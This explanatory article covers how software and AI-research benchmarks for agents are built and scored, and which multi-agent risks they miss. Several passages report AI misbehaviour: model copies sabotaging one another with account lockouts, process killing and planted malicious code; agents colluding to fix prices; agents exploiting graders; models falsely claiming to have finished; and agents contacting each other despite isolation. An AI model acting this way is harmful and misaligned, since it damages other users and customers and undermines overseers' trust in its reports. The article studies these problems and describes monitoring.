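# Single-agent benchmarks for software and AI research tasks, and the multi-agent risks they may miss

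## What it means to test one agent or many

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act on files, programs or the internet as well as reply in text. Developers and outside researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most benchmarks for software engineering and AI research are single-agent benchmarks, in which one agent works alone on each task and is scored separately. In ordinary use, several agents may edit the same code, draw on the same computing budget or exchange messages on behalf of different people. Research on how agents behave in these settings is still new. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's account of experiments on its own Claude models, reports that "a lot of uncertainty" remains about what interaction between agents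 looks like at scale.

### A bug report for one agent

Suppose a user of a calendar program complains that meetings running past midnight appear on the wrong day, and the program's maintainer passes the complaint to a coding agent. The agent's language model can only take in and produce text, so to do anything else it needs a harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The harness shows the model the bug report, runs the commands the model writes, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. After some rounds, the agent has found the function that handles dates, written a small test that reproduces the fault, changed two lines and run the test again. The result is a patch, a set of changes to a codebase. If the agent submits the patch for merging into a codebase it shares with others, the submission is a pull request.

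To turn this episode into a benchmark task, a tester saves the code as it stood before the repair and puts it in a sandbox with the bug report. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to cut the agent off from other systems and other agents. The tester also needs a grader, which turns the agent's work into a score. For a bug, the natural grader is a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass on a correct repair. For less clear-cut work, it may be a formula, a written rubric or a second model. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, roughly follows this method with real bug reports.

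Coding is a fair example to start from because software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls by agents on Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. But AI research tasks can also have one agent work on one closed problem and receive one verdict. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the benchmark CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm that it can replicate the results.

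A benchmark score measures the model and its harness together. A good model with a clumsy file viewer may miss a bug it would find with a better viewer, so two scores are comparable only if the tester knows which harness each model used.

### Why testers keep agents apart

One good reason to test an agent in isolation is that testers can repeat the test. A language model can take a different path each time it runs, so a single success on the calendar bug might be luck. A tester can reset the sandbox to the same state, run the task fifty times, and use the share of successes to estimate how reliably the agent fixes the bug. This is much harder when a second agent is working in the same code, because what each agent finds there depends on what the other has just done.

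Comparing models depends on testing them under the same conditions. If two models start from identical files, with the same tools and time limit, a large and stable difference in their scores is evidence that the models differ.

Isolation also lets a tester trace an error to its source. When a lone agent fails to repair the calendar, the tester can read the record of its actions and look for the step where it went wrong. Suppose instead that one agent changes how the program stores dates, another adjusts the code that displays them, and each patch passes every test on its own. When merged, the patches put every meeting on the wrong day. A grader could not have found an error in either patch alone, and it is not obvious which agent should lose the point.

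It is also hard to learn what causes a change in results by adding agents to a test one at a time. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that the features of these systems tend to change together. A new arrangement of agents may alter at once who can talk to whom, which files they share, who holds which permissions and how much a supervisor can see. If the result then differs, the tester can't tell which of these changes caused it. Testing a single agent in a sandbox avoids most of this problem, but it leaves out every event that takes two agents to produce.

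### Four ways to run more than one agent

"Many agents" can describe arrangements that have little in common, and loose talk about swarms and teams tends to run them together.

The simplest way to use many agents is to run them independently in parallel. A tester might give the calendar bug to ten copies of an agent, each in its own sandbox, and keep the best patch. A company might give a thousand unrelated bugs to a thousand agents. In both cases, nothing one agent writes reaches another, however many agents there are.

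Yang and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one with at least two participants whose outputs can affect one another, whether through messages, shared state such as common files, collective decisions or delegated actions. They explicitly exclude repeated sampling inside one participant, so parallel attempts do not make a system multi-agent. The definition does not depend on the number of models. Thirty copies of one model that share a message board form a multi-agent system, while a single participant that consults three different models before it answers does not.

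A lead agent with subagents is harder to classify. The lead agent might send one subagent to search the calendar's code for date handling and another to write tests, then combine their results. Yang and colleagues count orchestrated teams and hierarchies as multi-agent systems when the members act as separate participants, but they exclude a pipeline of planner, critic and verifier if all its steps stay within one participant. The classification therefore depends on whether the subagents are merely stages in one agent's procedure or participants that others can address separately and whose outputs change what the rest of the system does. Some cases are borderline under this definition, so testers have to state how they classify a given product.

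Delegation of this kind is already a normal way to work. When Anthropic sorted sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, into nine kinds of activity, one was orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines. Anthropic also says delegation is the arrangement that current models handle best. An agent can treat a subagent much like any other tool, sending it a well-defined request and getting a well-defined result back.

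Peers with a common goal have no such neat interface. They are long-lived, none is clearly in charge, and they must work out among themselves who does what. Anthropic set up a group of 45 such agents, giving each its own virtual machine, access to a shared forum and the same instruction to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also ran the ordinary parallel method, which assigns separate agents to separate sections of code.

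With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the parallel agents found 21 vulnerabilities over 6.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and the 45 peers found 266 over 27 million. The peers found about three times as many per token, but about half of their finds lay outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the parallel agents. When the researchers counted only the core directories, the two methods seemed comparable. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. The peers built tools for themselves and specialised, which separate agents could not have done for one another. But they were also free to search where they liked, and the figures do not separate the benefit of contact from that of this freedom.

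In the remaining arrangement, the agents serve different users but work in the same environment. Two programmers might each send an agent into one repository, or buyers' agents might deal with sellers' agents in a market. The agents form a system as soon as one agent's output can change another's situation, even though nobody built them as a team and perhaps nobody thinks of them as a system. A tester can score peers with a common goal by their joint product, but agents with different users may have conflicting goals. If one user wants the calendar written in the programming language Rust and another wants it in Go, success for either agent may be failure for the other, and someone has to decide whose interests the score should reflect.

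An arrangement can also change while the agents run. Subagents can start to overwrite one another's files, an interaction their lead agent never planned. Parallel attempts stay separate only while the sandbox keeps them isolated. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test made contact with one another, although the test's design was supposed to prevent it.

### Worse work and harmful action

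A group of agents can fail by doing the job badly, or by doing something harmful or unauthorised, regardless of how well it does the job.

Anthropic's experiments contain clear cases of both. In one experiment, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared repository. Groups of 80 agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them, often because the patches conflicted and the agents abandoned them. This is waste, because the agents had permission to write code and open pull requests but achieved little by doing so.

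In another experiment, each of three copies of a model was told to convert the same program into a different language, and none knew at the start that the others existed. They disabled one another's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

Yang and colleagues count a change in a group's accuracy, agreement or behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a stated protected property or boundary. This distinction is useful outside security as well. It requires someone to write down beforehand what the agents must not do. A drop in the success rate from 80% to 50% means the agents completed fewer tasks, but it is not evidence that they sabotaged anything.

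A group can also cooperate well toward a harmful end. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game where they had identical wholesale costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. As coordination, this was quick and competent, but customers in a real market would have paid higher prices.

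The evidence is too limited to establish or rule out a general link between clumsy teamwork and dangerous conduct, so evaluations need to measure both. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which left so many pull requests unmerged, also did badly in the conflict over languages, where most of their runs ended by force or without any settlement. But Mythos Preview merged most of its pull requests in the game experiment, and the company reports that Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before they resolved the conflict productively. All of these models come from one developer and were tested in a handful of artificial settings.

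A failure in a group of agents does not show that the group caused it. An agent that deletes the wrong directory when it works alone may well do the same among twenty others. To show that the group caused the failure, researchers would need to find an interaction effect, a change in outcome that disappears when the agents have no contact with each other. Yang and colleagues warn that researchers who overlook this can mistake a failure that merely occurred in a multi-agent setting for one that depended on it.

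### How many agents now run side by side

These distinctions matter in practice because agents no longer work only one at a time. The best public figures on this come from Anthropic, which published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. Citing that publication, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

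*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked more hours than employees, by a ratio of 6 to 1. Agent hours had overtaken human hours only in March, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, and the ratio in Anthropic's research organisations had reached 19 to 1.

Both figures come from one company, which sells the agents and probably uses them more heavily than almost anyone else. The figures count agents that run at the same time, whether or not they affect one another. Thirty thousand agents working on unrelated tasks would be independent parallel attempts, not a multi-agent system as defined above. The published figures do not show how many of the 30,000 shared files, budgets or messages, but it would be surprising if none did in a company where many agents work on related code and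 experiments.

People cannot watch all their agents themselves. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic leaves most of the watching to software. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, an automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. That is more than 21,000 blocked actions. A second system reviews records afterwards and, according to Mint, passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. The company says it designed the monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. How well it catches the gradual behaviour is much harder to judge from a count of blocked actions, because each step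 in a harmful joint plan can look harmless by itself.

The agent that repaired the calendar may have earned its score working alone in a sandbox and then been deployed among thousands of other agents. What can we learn from that score about the group?

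## How software engineering benchmarks are built and scored

The meaning of a SWE-bench score depends largely on how its creators chose the tasks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from GitHub, a website where open-source projects store code and review changes to it. These projects keep records of past bugs, along with the fixes and tests that contributors wrote for them, so a tester can build many tasks like the calendar repair from real bugs. Several later benchmarks use the same design with different tasks.

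### From a merged pull request to a task

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept only those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (GitHub's name for a bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's test files, which suggests that the contributor wrote tests for the repair. About 11,400 candidates remained.

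The researchers then restored the code to the version each contributor had started from, added the contributor's tests, and recorded which ones failed. They applied the contributor's repair and ran the tests again. If no test changed from failing to passing, they discarded the candidate, since its tests could not detect the repair. They also discarded candidates that would not install, and those whose tests called a function created in the repair, because a model would have no way to infer its name. This left 2,294 tasks.

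These test runs also determine which tests are used to grade patches. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the repair, check whether a patch fixes the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both times, check whether a patch has broken something that used to work. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

During an evaluation, the model receives the issue text and the old code but not the tests. The grader applies the model's patch to a fresh copy of the old code and runs both sets of tests. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, so a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests scores the same as no patch. The benchmark score is the fraction of tasks resolved. Each task counts equally, whether the original repair took one line or several hundred.

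### Two patches by Claude 2

One task comes from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user wanted two charts side by side with a shared vertical axis. The option for this accepts True and False, but the user wrote 1 instead of True. Matplotlib stopped with an error, so the user filed an issue saying that it should also accept 1 and 0.

The old code converted the option's value to an internal setting if it was strictly a Python Boolean (true or false). Otherwise, it accepted only four particular words, so it rejected the number 1. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, extended the Boolean check to include 1 and 0. The patch passed all 40 of the task's tests, one fail-to-pass and 39 pass-to-pass. The grader marked the task as resolved, which was worth 1/2,294 of the total, or about 0.04 percentage points.

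The maintainers' fix instead treated every non-text value as true or false and removed a related warning. Jimenez and colleagues found it more concise and readable than Claude 2's, but readability does not affect the grade.

Claude 2 failed a task from astropy, a library for astronomers. Astropy could read a certain kind of data file only if the commands in it were in capitals, and a user asked for it to accept lowercase too. Claude 2 changed the pattern that recognised the commands to lowercase, so it no longer matched capitals. The patch failed the fail-to-pass test and also broke pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing features still work. Without the pass-to-pass tests, a patch could fix the reported problem, break something else and still count as a success.

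In both cases, Claude 2 wrote a single patch without running any code, rather than working as an agent. When given the files that the human repair had changed, it resolved only 4.8% of the tasks. When a keyword search chose the files instead, it resolved 1.96%, the best result the researchers reported for that setup in October 2023. The later rise in scores therefore comes partly from better models and partly from giving models tools and letting them try things out.

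### What Verified and Pro changed

By August 2024, the best agents resolved 20% of the full SWE-bench set, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI suspected that many of the remaining tasks were unfair. In one, a user reported that the scikit-learn library ignored an option and asked whether he was missing something. The hidden test passed only if the repaired code issued a warning in the exact words the maintainers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not read.

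OpenAI asked 93 Python developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers judged each task, and it was removed if any of them had a serious objection. This ruled out 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on these, compared with 16% on the original set. Verified contains a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so at least part of the increase came from removing unfair tasks.

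Most of the 500 tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI built *SWE-Bench Pro* to resemble the work of a company's engineers more closely, and excluded repairs of only a few lines. The average human solution in Pro changes 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench.

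SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Anyone can download 731 of them. Scale AI keeps another 858 secret so that it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from private code that it bought from startups. For the public and secret sets, Scale AI chose projects whose licences make it legally awkward for AI companies to train on their code.

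The team also had people rewrite each vague issue, add a list of requirements, and name any functions that the tests expected to find. This makes the grading fairer, but it also removes part of the job. If a user complains that a calendar shows meetings on "the wrong day", a programmer may have to find out which day the user considers right, but in Pro someone has already done this. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how well a model implements a change once it has been given significant detail, not how well it resolves ambiguity.

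In tests by Deng and colleagues, GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks but 15.7% of those from the startups. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial code. Models may also have seen some of the public code in training despite the licences, and the scores alone do not show how much each factor contributes.

### High scores and broken tasks

Agents' best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. This was slower than earlier progress, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of these tasks.

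Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such tasks, but this one passed their checks and the later human review. Other tests covered work that the description left out. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the original pull request had fixed three issues and the tests checked all three, but the agent received the text of only one.

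OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the 500. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of Verified was flawed, which is closer to 16% than to 59.4%. Even 82 flawed tasks matter a great deal near the top of the scale, because an agent that scores 80.9% has only about 95 tasks left to solve, and flawed ones could make up most of them.

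GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new option that the issue did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording of the description, so they had seen at least some of this material in training. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only the task's identifier.

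OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. By then the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of this rise may reflect different test settings, since Deng and colleagues had themselves measured 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those broken. Human engineers judged 249 tasks broken, with five engineers reviewing each task. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

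Agents pass some of the broken tasks, so their true scores are not necessarily higher than reported. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes out of 731 tasks. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes came from tasks that OpenAI judged broken. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little and accept an incomplete repair. On others, an agent may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Some errors raise the score and others lower it, and nobody can correct for them without reviewing the tasks one by one.

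The Verified audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was not a good way to find lenient tests. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate study by Wang and colleagues, who found that 7.8% of patches counted as resolved failed developer-written tests.

### Terminal-Bench and the effect of the harness

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of computer work. An agent receives a command line and an instruction, for example to compile a program, configure a system or train a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks as written by hand rather than drawn from pull requests. Each task also has a closed environment, a set of tests and a worked solution that proves the task is possible. The score is again the share of tasks that pass.

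Gorinova and colleagues use Terminal-Bench to show how much the harness affects a model's score. They compared nine entries on its public leaderboard that all used Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. The margin of error on each result was under three points. Harnesses differ in their instructions and tools, how they handle a command that hangs, and whether they make the model retry after a failure. Some models also let the user set how much computation goes into each answer, which can change the score even with the same model and harness.

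Gorinova and colleagues work for Tessl, which has built its own system for directing coding agents, so they have a reason to stress the importance of what surrounds the model. But OpenAI had already noted a large effect in 2024, when GPT-4's score on an easier subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. A leaderboard may still exaggerate what an ordinary user would gain by switching harnesses, because people who submit a harness can adjust it to suit the benchmark.

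One remedy is to run every model in the same simple harness. The SWE-bench website ranks models this way, separately from its main ranking of whole systems. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, similarly uses one basic harness for Pro and for SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Its evaluation also required a change to Pro's official environment, because agents could otherwise find the correct repair in the project's saved history. A common harness makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can understate the ability of a model that works better with other tools.

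An agent's harness may change when it joins a group. The agent may need tools for sending messages and reading shared files, and it may get new instructions about its role. If so, its solo score was measured on a different system from the one running in the group.

Models still had room to improve on Terminal-Bench in mid-2026. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 sampled tasks using the benchmark's unmodified harness. *TerminalWorld* (2026) makes the more basic complaint that tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do every day, so a high score may not carry over to routine work.

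Other researchers have made the tasks much longer. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) introduced 20 tasks, on which agents averaged 27 million tokens per attempt. In June 2026, the best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to exploit the environment or the grader to avoid the intended work. The benchmark's designers had people attack the tests in advance and added several layers of checks. Such precautions matter more as agents get better at finding shortcuts.

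### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

A maintainer may send back a patch that passes every test. Jimenez and colleagues give an example from requests, a library for fetching web pages. Their small model, SWE-Llama, fixed a fault in how the library handled text, and its patch passed all 81 tests. But the patch did not use the project's existing function for this job, which covered more cases. The researchers called the success lucky and thought a human reviewer would probably object.

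Gorinova and colleagues cite evidence that this is common. In the review they cite, four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified looked at 296 patches by agents, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human work. Some patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not really fix the problem. The agents had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments, which human contributors normally can, and the newest agents dated from late 2025. The result suggests that a score of 60% shouldn't be read as 60% of bugs fixed, but it doesn't prove that agents can't write acceptable patches.

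Agents' results on real pull requests are more mixed. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents on GitHub. Maintainers merged 83% of those from OpenAI's Codex but only 43% of those from GitHub's Copilot. They merged 84% of changes to documentation, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make programs faster. These rates can't be used to rank the agents by ability, because people gave them different jobs in different projects.

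Maintainers also reject patches for reasons mostly unrelated to the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which covers 8,106 attempted bug fixes, found that the reasons fixes went unmerged included workflow and timing problems, as well as failing tests and incomplete repairs.

A maintainer's acceptance does not prove that a patch is good either. According to *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), maintainers merged 57% of agents' speed improvements and 65% of people's, and the two groups of patches were about equally maintainable on standard measures. But the median time to merge was about two minutes for agent patches, which leaves almost no time for review, compared with over two and a half hours for human patches.

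*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged performance fixes by agents. Eighteen delivered the promised gain, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Agents had added tests to many of these fixes, but in 17 of 28 cases the tests also passed on the old code, so SWE-bench's filter would have rejected them.

Some faults appear only after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later corrective fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. The agent that wrote the original pull request also wrote the fix in about 70% of cases. At the time of merging, the patches that later needed a fix differed little from the rest.

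### What a pass is good for

A pass on SWE-bench means that a particular agent, in a particular harness, wrote a patch that passed a particular set of tests on a frozen copy of the code. This is reasonable evidence that the agent can find and fix similar bugs, but much weaker evidence that the patch will be easy to maintain, that the agent would have asked a sensible question about an unclear request, or that it can improve its work after criticism. Because the copy is frozen, nobody else edits the code while the agent is working on it.

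Tests of this kind are still useful because, once someone has built the tasks, a computer can grade thousands of patches by the same standard without human effort. Jimenez and colleagues also designed their method so that testers could keep adding tasks from new pull requests, including ones created after a model was trained.

Human review is slower than running tests, and its results vary from one occasion to the next. When the four maintainers looked again at human patches that their projects had already merged, they approved only 68% of them. Their judgment reflects a project's needs better than tests do, but developers could not practically collect it for every version of a model.

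The flaws in the tasks also matter less for large differences in scores than for small ones. Claude 2 resolved fewer than 2% of the original tasks in 2023, and by early 2026 agents resolved about 80% of Verified. The task sets and harnesses changed in between, and training exposure inflated some of the later scores, but these effects are unlikely to explain most of the gain. However, a few flawed tasks or a better harness could easily produce a two-point gap between agents that both score around 80%.

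## How AI research benchmarks are built and scored

A test can show that a bug is fixed, but most AI research has no such end point. A researcher who wants a model to train faster can always try to save another minute, so a result such as "training took 41 minutes" is hard to judge without a comparison. Benchmark designers have compared agents with experts working on the same problem and with past entrants in public contests, and have scored agents' work against a checklist written for a published paper.

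### Experts on the same problem

Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench in 2024. It has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, which agents and human experts attempt under time limits. Most come with a scoring function that measures how good the current solution is. An agent can change some training code, run the function, and keep the change if the score goes up.

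Whether agents outperform human experts depends on how much time both get. In the first RE-Bench results, agents did better than the experts early on but fell behind when both had more time. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on its own benchmark.

RE-Bench scores are continuous, but some uses require a pass or fail result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets the pass mark for each problem at the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. If three experts scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, an agent would need 0.6 to pass. The expert who scored 0.4 would fail, so the pass mark represents typical expert work rather than the least an expert would produce.

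RE-Bench now serves mainly as part of a larger collection. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite includes five of RE-Bench's seven problems. Newer benchmarks use the same kind of scoring for other research tasks. In PostTrainBench, for example, an agent has a fixed time to improve a small language model's answers to test questions.

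### Medals from past contests

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the model that makes the best predictions on a set of data. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 past Kaggle contests into tasks for agents. They started with 5,673 completed contests, dropped those that Kaggle's users had organised, and checked the remaining 586 by hand. One chosen contest is about how quickly the mRNA in COVID-19 vaccines breaks down, and another is about reading ancient scrolls.

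The agent receives the contest's description and data and has 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. Kaggle often keeps the true answers for its test data secret, so Chan and colleagues usually set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test set. They compare the agent's score with the contest's old leaderboard and award the medal that a human entrant would have won with that score. In a contest with 2,000 teams, the top 200 earn at least a bronze medal and the top 14 earn gold. The benchmark score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal.

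The best agent in October 2024 used OpenAI's o1-preview model and AIDE, a harness designed for Kaggle contests, and won medals in 16.9% of attempts. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE but only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose harnesses, in which it often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. When the time limit was raised from 24 hours to 100, GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 11.8% of attempts. Adding a second graphics processor made no clear difference, and in the logs that the researchers read, the agent never tried to use it.

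Agents and human medallists competed under different conditions, so their medals aren't directly comparable. People often had weeks or months for a contest, while the agents had a day but could use techniques invented after the contest ended. The agents might also have seen winning solutions in training. To test for this, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to make the contests hard to recognise. GPT-4o's score only fell from 8.5% to 8.4%, although this doesn't rule out the problem for later models.

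By October 2025, the agent in *The FM Agent* (2025) had a medal rate of 43.56% across all 75 contests. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports 85.71%, but the two results can't be compared directly. The second figure represents six medals in seven contests, with one attempt at each, and the seven came from the 22 contests that Chan and colleagues had rated least complex. One more failure would have lowered the score to 71%.

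### What repeated attempts measure

Chan and colleagues also measured how much it helps to try again. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent enters the same contest ten times and wins a medal twice. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of these contain only failures. The chance that three attempts chosen at random include a medal is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The general formula for c successes in n attempts is

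pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 1, this gives the ordinary success rate, which is 20% in the example. A tester calculates the value for each task and then takes the average.

o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. If every attempt at every contest had had the same independent 16.9% chance, eight attempts would have produced a medal about 77% of the time. The real gain was much smaller because contests differ in difficulty. An agent that wins a medal in some contests nearly every time and in others almost never gains little from further attempts at either.

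Best-of-k applies the same idea to continuous scores by keeping the highest of k results. If three attempts score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, their average is 0.53 and the best of three is 0.9. The expected best of two is 0.77, the average of the higher score in each of the three possible pairs. Because the result depends on k, reports should always state k with a best-of-k score. Comparing one side's best attempt with the other side's average is misleading.

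Both measures also assume that someone can tell which attempt was best. This is easy when the scoring function is available, as it is for most RE-Bench problems. In MLE-bench, the agent can check only that its file has the right format. In the 100-hour experiment, GPT-4o sometimes lost medals over time because AIDE had picked a worse solution as its best. So pass@8 may overstate what eight attempts give a user who can't check the answers.

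Both measures describe repeated solo attempts that have no contact with one another, so they don't measure how a group of agents would perform. If eight agents could exchange messages, one might find an error in the data and warn the other seven, or it might persuade them to adopt a bad method. Their joint chance of a medal could therefore be higher or lower than the solo pass@8, and more solo attempts would not show which.

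### Replicating a paper

Unlike a contest, which has one number to optimise, a research paper usually contains many experiments and claims. Starace and colleagues at OpenAI built a benchmark from 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. The agent receives a paper, with some clarifications from its authors, and must write code that reproduces the results. It can search the internet but may not use the authors' code. The testers then run the agent's code on a fresh machine, which helps them tell real results from numbers the agent simply wrote into its files.

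One of each paper's authors helped write a rubric that breaks the replication into small pass-or-fail requirements, with 8,316 across all the papers. Some cover whether the agent wrote the right code, others whether the code runs, and others whether the results match the paper's. More important parts of the paper carry more weight. If the main experiment has a weight of 3 and a side experiment has a weight of 1, an agent that earns half the credit for the main experiment and full credit for the side experiment scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4, or 62.5%.

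PaperBench gives partial credit, unlike SWE-bench, where a patch that fails one test gets nothing. An agent can earn points on PaperBench for sensible code without reproducing any results, so an agent that averages 21% may not have fully replicated any of the papers.

A human expert can take tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini model for most of the grading, at about $66 per paper. When they tested the model on attempts that people had already graded, its grades matched the human grades on about 83% of requirements. Random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of requirements, but consistently lenient grading would raise every score.

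Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score in the main experiment, 21.0%, while o1 scored 13.2%. Most models tended to stop early, claiming either to have finished or to have hit a problem they couldn't solve. The researchers then tried a harness that prevented an early stop and told the model to work in small steps. With this harness, o1 overtook Claude, 24.4% to 16.1%.

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning as a human baseline. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. o1 led at first but improved little after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. The comparison seems to favour people, because it uses their best attempt while o1's result appears to be an average over repeated runs.

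More recent benchmarks rely even less on a fixed target. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends replication to other sciences, *ARE-bench* (2026) uses real researchers' sessions and workspaces, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents open scientific problems.

### From success rates to a time horizon

Medal rates and replication scores have different units, and neither shows how large a task an agent can do. Kwa and colleagues proposed measuring task size by how long people take. They gave 170 software and research tasks to skilled people and used the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. The tasks ranged from picking out a file, which took seconds, to speeding up a financial program thirtyfold, which took eight hours. Each agent attempted each task about eight times.

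Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. To describe this decline, METR fits a curve for each agent:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and b are parameters fitted for the agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent itself can run, and agents are often several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

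The number b sets how quickly success declines. Dividing p by 1 − p gives the odds of success, and the formula then becomes

p / (1 − p) = exp(b(log2 h − log2 t))

Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds by exp(−b), so going from one hour to two changes the odds by the same factor as going from eight to sixteen.

Time Horizon 1.1, METR's (2026) update to its method, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite. METR had put the model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, which is about 3.42 doublings shorter. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so exp(3.42b) = 4, and b, the drop in log-odds per doubling of task length, is about 0.41. Each doubling therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so the predicted odds are about 1 to 2, or a 33% chance of success.

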